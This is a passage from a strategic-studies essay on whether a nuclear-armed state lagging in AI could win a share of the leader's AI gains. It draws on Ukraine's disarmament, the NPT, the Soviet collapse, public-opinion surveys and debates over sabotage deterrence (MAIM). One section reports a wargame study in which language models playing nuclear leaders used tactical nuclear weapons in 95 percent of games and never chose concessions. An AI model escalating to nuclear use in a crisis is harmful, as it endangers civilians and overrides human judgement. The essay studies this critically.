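Ukraine still received compensation for the warheads. Steven Pifer, who worked on the negotiations as an American diplomat, gives the terms in *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011). Russia would dismantle the strategic warheads and compensate Ukraine for their uranium with fuel rods for its power stations. It would also write off part of Ukraine's energy debt, later set at $400–520 million, to pay for the uranium in the shorter-range warheads. The United States promised at least $175 million to help destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. By April 1996 it had committed almost $400 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*.

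The two countries exchanged warheads for fuel on a monthly schedule. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and receive fuel rods containing 100 tons of uranium. Either side could stop if the other fell behind. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt threatened to delay the last warheads, but the two governments settled it in time for the final trains to leave by the end of the month.

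Moscow promised the debt relief in a private letter because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. A leader that paid one nuclear-armed laggard might want to keep the payment secret for a similar reason.

Ukraine also wanted a security guarantee. The United States would offer only "assurances", and had the other delegations confirm that their word for "guarantee" carried this weaker meaning. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. In *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre 2026), Pifer recalls telling the Ukrainians that Washington would not send the 82nd Airborne Division if Russia broke its word.

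Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and its foreign minister declined to attend the consultation that the memorandum called for. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026) reported that former President Clinton wrote on the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026 that Ukraine had kept its side and had every right to expect the others to keep theirs. Ukraine still had warheads to withhold while the other governments were delivering the fuel and debt relief. The security promises had to last after the warheads were gone, and by 2026 Ukraine had had none for thirty years.

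The deal is also a doubtful example of compellence. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990, four years after the Chornobyl nuclear accident, that the country would have no nuclear weapons. Western governments also had leverage. Pifer (2019) argues in *Ukraine, nuclear weapons and the trilateral statement 25 years later* that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost most Western aid and the cheap international loans that its shrinking economy needed. The historian Mariana Budjeryn told Arms Control Today that Ukraine wanted a fair deal and got one (*When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*).

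### A share for everyone who abstains

The NPT offers nearly every country a more modest bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can share equipment, materials and knowledge commit to doing so. The nuclear powers also promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty is probably the closest international law comes to a rule that countries which give up a dangerous technology should share in its benefits, and members do not have to threaten anyone to qualify.

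However, the treaty does not say how much help anyone is owed, so nobody can point to a specific shortfall. Members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades about the slow pace of disarmament. They had the most leverage in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended and they had to decide whether to renew it. They extended it indefinitely. A laggard that accepted limits on its AI in return for a share of the gains might do better with an agreement that both sides had to renew, so that the limits would end if the payments did.

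Sharing nuclear technology also spreads latency, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Similarly, a leader that paid the laggard in AI chips for not building dangerous AI would be supplying the means to build it.

### What could an armed laggard sell?

Although a laggard with nuclear weapons cannot promise never to build them, Russia and India, both nuclear-armed, found other things to sell.

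In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of weapons uranium. The two governments expected the sale to earn Russia about $12 billion over twenty years. According to Russia Matters, the fuel provided about 10 percent of American electricity for years. The United States was buying useful fuel as well as making the world safer, and Russia kept thousands of warheads.

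India never joined the NPT and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the United States and the other main suppliers agreed to allow sales of civilian reactors and fuel to India. In return India opened more of its civilian plants to inspection and continued its moratorium on tests. But Washington also wanted India as a partner against China, so it is hard to tell how much the restraint contributed to the deal.

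| Seller | What it sold | What it obtained | Could an armed laggard sell this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | A freeze on making plutonium | Oil for about eight years, but no reactors | Yes, as a limit on enlarging its arsenal |
| Ukraine, 1994 | All the warheads on its soil | Fuel, debt relief, help with dismantling, and promises that Russia broke | Only by giving up its deterrent |
| NPT members without weapons | A promise not to build any | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | No |
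| Russia, 1993 | Uranium from surplus warheads | An expected $12 billion | Only if it has warheads to spare |
| India, 2008 | Inspection of civilian plants and a continued halt to tests | Access to foreign reactors and fuel | Yes, and perhaps inspection of AI data centres too |

The obvious offer for a country like China is a limit on new warheads. China had about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. As with latency, the threat would be to keep building. But the first bomb restricts what a rival can safely do far more than the six-hundredth does. Suppose the leader had a missile shield that stopped 95 percent of incoming warheads. About 30 of 600 would get through, or 50 of 1,000, and either would be a catastrophe. If the shield stopped 99.9 percent, an arsenal of 1,000 would land about one warhead on average, and an arsenal of 600 would have roughly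 an even chance of landing any. The leader might then pay a good deal for the limit, but the limit would stop the laggard from adding warheads just when it needed more for its own protection.

A country might find it easier to get paid for restraint in AI than for nuclear restraint. A country that is behind can worry the leader by skipping safety tests to catch up, or by publishing the weights of a model that criminals could use. Volpe's argument suggests that such a country would have the most leverage while it was close enough to be dangerous but not so far along that nobody would trust it to stop. China might be in that range now. Checking compliance would be harder than with uranium, because a country can hide a copy of a model much more easily than an enrichment plant, but inspectors could watch the large data centres needed to train the most capable systems.

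The laggard's missiles could help bring about such a deal even if it doesn't threaten to fire them. They make attacking its data centres riskier, which weakens the threat of preventive war that rules out payment in Spaniel's model.

### How the Soviet Union lost

The Soviet Union had far more to sell, and to threaten with, than any of these countries. It was close to its peak of roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in 1985, and it still had about 30,000 when it dissolved in December 1991. Its economy had been falling behind those of the United States, Western Europe and Japan for years. The oil price then roughly halved in 1986, which cut the foreign earnings that paid for imported grain. The Soviet collapse is the closest real case to a nuclear power losing to rivals that outgrew it and won over its allies and many of its own people, without fighting it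 directly.

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks the real surprise of the Soviet collapse is that there was no great war, since the country's rulers had a huge army and enough weapons to destroy the world. One reason they didn't start one may be that the losses came separately, so Moscow would have struggled to say whom it was threatening.

| What Moscow lost | How it happened | Who would have had to obey a threat |
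|---|---|---|
| Communist rule in Poland, 1989 | Voters rejected the communists in a partly free election | The people of an allied country |
| The Berlin Wall, 1989 | An East German official announced by mistake that the border was open at once | Crowds in East Berlin |
| East Germany, 1990 | Voters chose parties that wanted unification, and governments then negotiated the terms | East German voters, West Germany and its allies |
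| The Baltic republics, 1991 | They declared independence, and Moscow recognised it after a failed coup | People whom Moscow considered its own citizens |
| The Soviet Union itself, 1991 | The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve it | Among others, the Russian president, who was about to take over the nuclear codes |

The negotiations over Germany were the only case in which Moscow faced a foreign government from which it could have demanded much. A nuclear threat could hardly have made Poles vote for communists, and the Soviet government would have been mad to fire missiles at Lithuania.

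Many historians put more weight on Gorbachev himself. Vladislav Zubok stresses Gorbachev's deep reluctance to use force. Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, though earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks to Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, by contrast, argue that economic decline had made the old foreign policy so expensive that even many conservative officials saw a need to retreat. If they are right, another leader might have fought harder over the terms but would have faced much the same pressure.

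Western governments also made retreat less frightening. President George H. W. Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall opened. In July 1990 NATO declared that its nuclear weapons were truly weapons of last resort. West Germany promised that a united Germany would have no more than 370,000 troops and no nuclear weapons of its own. Soviet leaders may also have found their own arsenal reassuring. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argued soon afterwards that nuclear weapons made Eastern Europe less necessary as a buffer, since no one could invade the Soviet Union without risking annihilation. On that view, a secure arsenal helps a power accept its decline. A state that is behind in AI might likewise accept its position much more calmly if it were sure of its missiles.

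Finally, Moscow needed to borrow. Its foreign debt roughly doubled between 1985 and 1991, to more than $60 billion. Yegor Gaidar, who directed Russia's economic reforms after the collapse, argued that a government so dependent on Western credit could not risk a bloody crackdown. When Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in the Lithuanian capital in January 1991, the European Community held up an aid package. A nuclear threat would have frightened off lenders even faster. Britain had felt the same pressure at Suez, and a laggard that needed the leader's chips or AI services would feel it too.

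### The money Moscow asked for

The Soviet Union obtained one substantial payment. It still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and, since the Second World War, had held a legal say in Germany's future. In September 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany offered 8 billion marks towards moving the troops home and housing them. Gorbachev said this was not enough, and three days later they settled on 12 billion marks plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, together worth about $9.5 billion.

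That was well under 1 percent of West Germany's annual output, and Moscow received it for withdrawing an army and giving its consent, each of which it could do only once. Gorbachev bargained hard, but his leverage came from soldiers and legal rights that West Germany could not get around without his cooperation. He did not threaten to use nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev had less to trade elsewhere. In July 1991 he asked the leaders of the main Western economies for large-scale help at a summit in London. A group of American and Soviet scholars had recently proposed giving $15–20 billion a year for three years in return for economic reforms. Gorbachev complained to Bush that the West had found $100 billion for the war over Kuwait. He left with technical advice and a form of associate membership in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Western leaders doubted that he would carry out the reforms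 and expected the money to disappear. The United States had already guaranteed $2.5 billion in loans for buying American food, which also helped its own farmers.

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart and Americans feared that someone might steal or sell its warheads, Congress created a fund to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By January 1994 the United States had agreed to provide nearly $800 million to Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to the *Statement by the Presidents of the United States, Russia, and Ukraine* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994). In 1998 some investors bought Russian debt because they thought the country was "too nuclear to fail". The IMF organised a $22.6 billion package that July, but it had paid out less than a quarter of the money when Russia defaulted in August. Fear of a nuclear power's collapse can therefore bring it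 money, although Russia's donors attached conditions and eventually let it default.

### Would another leader have done the same?

The attempted coup of August 1991 is a small test of whether everything depended on Gorbachev. The head of the KGB, the defence minister and other hardliners detained him and tried to take power. Sinovets notes, in the forum with Pifer and colleagues, that control over the nuclear arsenal was ambiguous for three days. The plotters wanted to save the Soviet Union, yet they demanded nothing from the West, and their nominal leader wrote to Bush that reform would continue. However, they had only three days and were mostly worried about Moscow.

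Boris Yeltsin then governed Russia through eight more years of decline. In December 1999 he reminded Clinton that Russia had a full nuclear arsenal, but he was objecting to criticism of his war in Chechnya, not asking for money. Britain and France also lost most of their empires after building nuclear weapons, under several different leaders, and never used a nuclear threat to keep a colony. Both were getting richer at the time and had American protection.

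Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next declining nuclear power will decline peacefully. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The Soviet collapse alone, one peaceful decline in one case, gives two in three. Adding Britain and France gives four in five, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of a serious nuclear threat. This estimate depends on the cases being alike, and a laggard in AI would differ from the Soviet Union in ways that could make it more dangerous. Gorbachev hoped that his country could recover by reforming and trading with the West. A laggard might believe that it could never catch up. It might also expect to lose its deterrent, whereas Soviet leaders had little reason by 1991 to fear losing theirs.

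Acceptance can also fade. American and West German officials had suggested in early 1990 that NATO would not expand eastwards, but nobody put this in a treaty, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999. In December 2021, with troops massed near Ukraine, Putin's government demanded that NATO pull its forces back to their 1997 positions. NATO refused, and Russia invaded Ukraine two months later. Russia was still making this demand in December 2026, according to Averre.

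## Surveys and simulated crises

Researchers can describe an imaginary crisis to hundreds of people and change one detail at a time, which historians cannot do with real events such as the Soviet collapse in 1991. In these surveys, many Americans approve of a nuclear strike that would save American soldiers' lives in a war. Far fewer approve when the story mentions only political losses. None of these studies asked about lost income.

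### Support for a nuclear strike

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tested whether Americans treat nuclear weapons as taboo, ruling them out whatever the military benefit. Respondents considered an attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was just as likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cares mainly about their military usefulness. This weak aversion is of limited help to a laggard demanding a tenth of the leader's AI income, because a nuclear strike would be of no use for collecting the money.

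Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. A representative sample of Americans considered the scenario in July 2015, according to Stanford News (2017); Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives the sample size as 620. In a mock news story, Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on Iranian civilians. In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 percent approved of the bombing if it killed 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent if it killed two million.

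In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults versions of this scenario in autumn 2024 to test how support for a nuclear strike depends on the stakes. In every version the United States would win the war without a nuclear strike, but the versions differed in how many of its troops would die first. When 40,000 troops were expected to die, 50 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the scenario mentioned no troop deaths, only political tension and opposition to the war at home, 14 percent did. For a strike that would kill two million, the figures were 36 and 15 percent.

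The version with only political consequences most resembles a dispute over AI income, but the resemblance is weak because Iran had attacked the United States, American troops were already fighting, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A country that was merely falling behind would probably find less support for a strike. Schwartz (2024) ran similar experiments in the United States and India and wrote in Lawfare that 37 to 54 percent supported nuclear use, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, based on a 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, describes a similar tension, in which people say they support the nuclear taboo but approve of nuclear strikes in some scenarios.

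Slovic and colleagues also asked about attitudes such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive respondents were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as the least punitive. More than 40 percent of them would have killed at least 100,000 civilians to save 100 American soldiers. But when the story included no troop deaths, support stayed at or below 20 percent even in this group. A laggard's punitive leader might therefore be dangerous in a war but not much more willing than other leaders to start one over money.

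People were keener on a strike that cut expected troop deaths from 8,000 to zero than on one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 lives. If people think about income in the same way, a payment that closes only a small part of a wide gap may seem hardly worth a risk. Among people who had first considered only the strike that would kill two million, overall support for a nuclear strike rose once they could choose the less deadly one. A laggard's officials might likewise see an attack on a few data centres as moderate if they compared it with an attack on cities, which could make them bolder.

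Ordinary citizens do not decide whether to launch missiles. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) cites an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public generally reacted the same way when researchers changed a scenario. But other studies have found that the two groups differ widely in how many support nuclear use at all. We may therefore learn more about leaders from the fall from 50 to 14 percent than from either percentage by itself.

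A government might also carry out a threat because it feared its citizens would punish it for bluffing. Rosendorf's *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited* reports an experiment with 1,000 Americans in which a president threatened North Korea, which used chemical weapons anyway. Respondents disapproved when the president backed down from an explicit nuclear threat, but not when he backed down from an ambiguous one. He lost more support by using nuclear weapons than by being caught bluffing. If the laggard's citizens felt the same way, their government could hint at nuclear war over a share of AI gains and then drop the demand without losing much support. The leading state would know this too, and would have less reason to believe the hint.

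### Willingness to give way

Schwartz and Horowitz studied threats from the target's perspective. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. In some versions, President Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch, and in others a computer would launch automatically. The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public, then about 1,060 more, and then 117 members of Parliament.

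In the first survey, people thought a nuclear launch was about 12 percentage points more likely when a computer was in charge. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat also rose, from 11 to 20 percent. Still, between 42 and 47 percent supported defying Russia. They knew that Britain had promised to defend Estonia, and some probably thought Russia was bluffing. All three surveys gave at least some support, though not consistently, to the idea that automation makes threats more credible or effective.

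This is closer to the leader's position than the Iran surveys are, because Britain has nuclear weapons and would be a target itself. But the threat was deterrent by Sechser's test, since NATO could comply by not attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz expect compellent threats to work less often, but they varied only who controlled the launch.

A real threat may influence voters in a similar way. Wucherpfennig and colleagues surveyed Germans about Russia's nuclear threats and found that people who considered them credible were less willing to send modern weapons to Ukraine. They argue that such threats can work by limiting what elected governments feel able to do. But their attempts to change how credible people found the threats had little effect, so it is unclear whether believing the threats made people oppose sending weapons or people who already opposed it were readier to believe Moscow. The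 leader's voters might also react differently to a demand for money, because paying a tenth would cost them something, while refusing to send a weapon costs them nothing.

Schaub's *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* uses experimental findings to compare the two kinds of threat. Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and mind losses more than gains. Schaub concludes that deterrence takes less effort than expected utility theory predicts, while compellence takes more. As the stakes and the threatened harm grow, the effort needed falls substantially for deterrence but only slightly for compellence. Threatening greater destruction would therefore help a state lagging in AI less when it demands a share of the gains than when it tries to deter an attack.

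The earlier example, in which $1 trillion was at stake and a nuclear war would cost the leader $100 trillion, shows roughly how large the difference might be. Under expected utility theory, the leader gave way to either threat once it put the risk of war above 1 percent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who developed prospect theory, estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. They also raised amounts to the power of 0.88, so that each further trillion matters a little less than the one before.

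- The war then feels like a loss of 2.25 × 100^0.88, or about 129.
- Holding off an attack means giving up a gain that feels like 1, so the leader holds off once the risk of war exceeds about 0.8 percent.
- Paying feels like a loss of 2.25, so the leader pays only once the risk exceeds about 1.7 percent.

This ignores people's tendency to exaggerate small probabilities, but it suggests the laggard might have to create about twice as much risk to obtain money as to prevent an attack. Compellence would then be harder than deterrence, but it could still work.

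Researchers could test this more directly with a survey describing a nuclear-armed country that has fallen behind in AI and demands $1 trillion under threat of attack. Some respondents would read that their country must start paying, and others that it already pays and must not stop. If the second group agreed to the demand more often, nuclear threats would be more effective for keeping a share of AI gains than for obtaining one.

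### Language models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

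Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model intended.

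At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices. Threats usually failed to make the opponent de-escalate.

| What one side did | Number of times | How often the opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Made an explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threat | 285 | 27% |
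| Took any nuclear action, including alerts and warnings | 268 | 25% |
| Used a tactical nuclear weapon or went further | 28 in one count | 14% in that count, 18% in another |

The opponent stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 73 percent of the explicit threats. De-escalating also did not mean complying. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and never chose any of them. Their most accommodating action was returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of their choices.

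These numbers are poor estimates of how well a nuclear threat works. Payne does not compare the 27 percent with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the threats could have helped, hurt or made no difference. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through on them, so its opponents learned to ignore them.

The scoring rules matter even more, because a model that backed down when threatened would usually lose territory, while one that escalated could gain it. Payne describes nuclear use in the games as compellence because it won territory without making opponents retreat. But this is closer to what Schelling called brute force, since the rules transferred the territory whether or not the loser agreed.

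In one scenario, two countries competed for the last accessible deposits of minerals that would decide technological leadership for a generation. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of them. In a game against Claude, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The rules did not allow the minerals to be divided, so the game did not test whether a desperate laggard could use a nuclear threat to get a smaller share, such as a tenth.

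The deadline seems to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a set deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, some of which described threats to national survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. A laggard whose rival grows a little every month faces no set deadline, but it might feel that it did if it expected its missiles to become useless by a certain date.

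### Would real leaders behave like this?

Critics doubt that we can learn much about a real crisis from results like these. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of his life to a machine, or follow its advice against his own judgement. In late 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which involved AI making nuclear decisions.

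Even if this is right, AI could influence the decision. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay expects groups of specialised models to help officials work out how an enemy might see a move or how a crisis might end. An official who would never let a model decide could still pick from the options it listed. If that list left out concessions, as the choices in Payne's games did, the official might not think of offering the laggard a share.

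People would probably be more cautious than the models. Payne describes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. The 95 percent figure is therefore a bad guide to how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons.

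Keay ran simulations with more realistic settings, including a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He supplied a model with military doctrine and historical cases, and repeated the process hundreds of times. Countries tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in one region, well before their own survival was in doubt. This rarely brought a clear victory, and stalemates, pauses and bargaining were more common. Keay reached similar conclusions about the threshold for nuclear use from exercises with human players, though he gives few details of how he ran them.

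American officials had a similar worry about Ukraine. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in the south collapsed. In one US government simulation, Moscow demanded that the West stop all military aid to Ukraine. This demand was compellent because the aid was already flowing. Officials evidently thought it plausible enough to simulate.

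If Keay is right, a laggard's nuclear threats could become believable before it faced destruction. But the countries in his simulations reached that point by losing battles, and a country whose economy is falling behind isn't necessarily fighting any. If it started a naval battle and began to lose, the leading country might well believe a nuclear threat meant to save the laggard's fleet, but still doubt one meant to collect a tenth of the leading country's AI income.

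## What strategists of the AI race conclude

Strategists of the AI race have paid more attention to threats that would stop a rival's AI than to threats that would win a share of it. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. They might begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then escalate to strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. No state has yet tested such a system, so the proposal rests on its supporters' judgement, and forecasts of how long nuclear deterrence will survive AI are also matters of judgement.

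### Stopping a project or sharing in it

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM a deterrence regime. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as limiting AI at home while threatening sabotage to coerce rivals into doing the same. By Sechser's test, either description can be right, depending on whether the rival has started training a superintelligence. A threat to prevent the training is deterrent, but once training has begun, a threat to stop it is compellent. The largest American and Chinese projects are already running, so most real MAIM threats would be at least partly compellent. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. That demand is clearly compellent, since the leader in AI would have to admit inspectors it does not admit now.

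A laggard's threat to stop the leader's AI development is much easier to believe than a threat meant to make the leader share the gains, because the laggard does not need the leader's cooperation to stop development. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run makes the run fail whatever the leader decides. But a laggard that wants a tenth of the leader's AI income cannot get it by wrecking the data centres, because the leader still has to agree to pay.

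The laggard could combine the two demands and say "share it or we will stop it". Suppose its income will be 150 if nobody builds superintelligence, 50 if the leader builds it alone and 200 if the leader builds it and shares. Suppose also that the leader would retaliate for sabotage, which would cost the laggard 20. The laggard then ends up with 130 if sabotage succeeds and 30 if it fails. It would rather attempt sabotage than be left out if the chance of success is above 20 percent, but it would rather have the share than attempt sabotage. If the leader expects 1,000 from keeping everything, 950 from sharing and 600 from a ruined project, it should share once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 12.5 percent. A 30 percent chance is above both thresholds, so the leader should believe the threat and share.

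A threat of sabotage is more promising than any nuclear threat, but it works only for a laggard that expects to do very badly. If the leader's success would leave the laggard with 140 instead of 50, even successful sabotage would make the laggard worse off, and the leader could ignore the threat. The threat also expires once the leader has finished the system and copied it to several well-protected sites, because the leader can then stop sharing its gains. The laggard would therefore do best to ask for something it could keep, such as chips on its own soil.

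A laggard that wants a share of the leader's income also has to identify itself to collect the money, whereas one that only wants to slow the leader down could sabotage it anonymously for years. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that secret attacks are hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists what a regime based on the threat of sabotage would need. Rivals would have to state clear red lines, be able to monitor them, and have the means and the will to act. Security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. A leader could therefore weaken a lagging rival's threat by improving its own security,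 which it has other good reasons to do.

### Would threats of sabotage work?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the laggard.

| Premise | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States builds superintelligence. | About 70% | AI that automates AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it. |
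| If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to leave it alone afterwards. | China might fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying. |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. | About 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. | Washington might think China was bluffing, or move its AI into hardened underground sites. |

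Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39 percent if each probability is ten points higher and falling to 15 percent if each is ten points lower.

Delaney estimates a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks of any kind slow AI by at least six months. Most of that chance comes from actions well short of nuclear use, because he thinks China is far more likely to hack a data centre than to fire a nuclear weapon at AI infrastructure. He also expects that a China worried enough to attack would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, so successful threats would probably bring it a joint delay and no income. Using a nuclear threat to win a tenth of American AI income would face further obstacles, and Delaney does not estimate the chance of that.

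Critics have attacked all three premises. Mueller suspects that China's leaders might be content to see the Americans reach AGI first if they thought China would be better at using it. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy the research that China hoped to copy. A laggard in this position might also never demand a share, because copying would already give it one.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba. They consider this especially likely if the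 rival's AI is clearly improving itself very quickly. On this view, a laggard's threat becomes believable only once the laggard has clear evidence of danger, which may come very late.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that MAIM would become unstable if covert sabotage stopped working and missile strikes were the only option left. The leader could try to deter such strikes by threatening the laggard's own AI industry, but Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker industry to destroy its rival's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something the laggard valued more, which would move the dispute closer to nuclear war.

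Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM, so it is sensible to make that temptation less dangerous. This argument supports preparing for sabotage more than it supports expecting sabotage to succeed. It also depends on the laggard seeing the leader's AI as a threat to its own survival, because a laggard that only expected to be poorer might well stay passive.

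### How long nuclear leverage might last

Any nuclear demand, for a halt or for a share, depends on the laggard's missiles still working, and Fearon expects them to. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he assumes that a threatened state would have time to respond and many ways of doing so, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into the leader's territory or stationing missile submarines in inland lakes. He sets aside the possibility that AI could control people's minds on a large scale, because little could be done in that case.

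Fearon compares a great-power conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Nuclear weapons turn the conflict into an auction of risk, like the one Powell describes, so a weaker side that cares more can win. Fearon concludes that even a state with AGI would have limited power to coerce a nuclear state over matters the nuclear state considered vital.

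The leader is also a nuclear state, so the same limit protects it from the laggard. A tenth of its AI income might not be vital to it, so the laggard might be able to extract that much, but only if it wanted the money enough to accept more risk than the leader would. If Fearon is right, the laggard also has no reason to hurry. Its missiles should give it about as much leverage in 2040 as they do now, so it can wait to see whether AI makes the leader rich.

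Winter-Levy and Lalwani also see a limit to how far anyone can coerce a nuclear power. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. North Korea's experience is also discouraging for a country that is behind in AI and has demands of its own. Nuclear weapons have helped protect North Korea's government for two decades, but it has been under international sanctions throughout that time.

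Strategists of the AI race are less sure than Fearon about timing. In their view, the important question is whether AI turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, a laggard's forces will at times be unusually vulnerable. Winter-Levy gives a Cold War precedent. From about the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, though it was never good enough for a disarming strike. A frightened laggard might keep its mobile missiles moving faster or give junior commanders authority to launch, and either would make an accident more likely.

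Winter-Levy also observes that leaders know what nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows what life would be like if another state won the AI race. That should make a state that is behind hesitate to risk nuclear war to avoid an outcome that might not be catastrophic.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects the missiles to be in danger much sooner. He argues that nuclear arsenals have been safe mainly because destroying them all would cost too much. By the mid-2030s, AI-aided research and development could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A country with an AI lead might then afford enough satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived its first strike.

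His argument depends on how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If interceptors cost only $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage, but that would require a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. A tenfold fall would only make the two weapons equally expensive.

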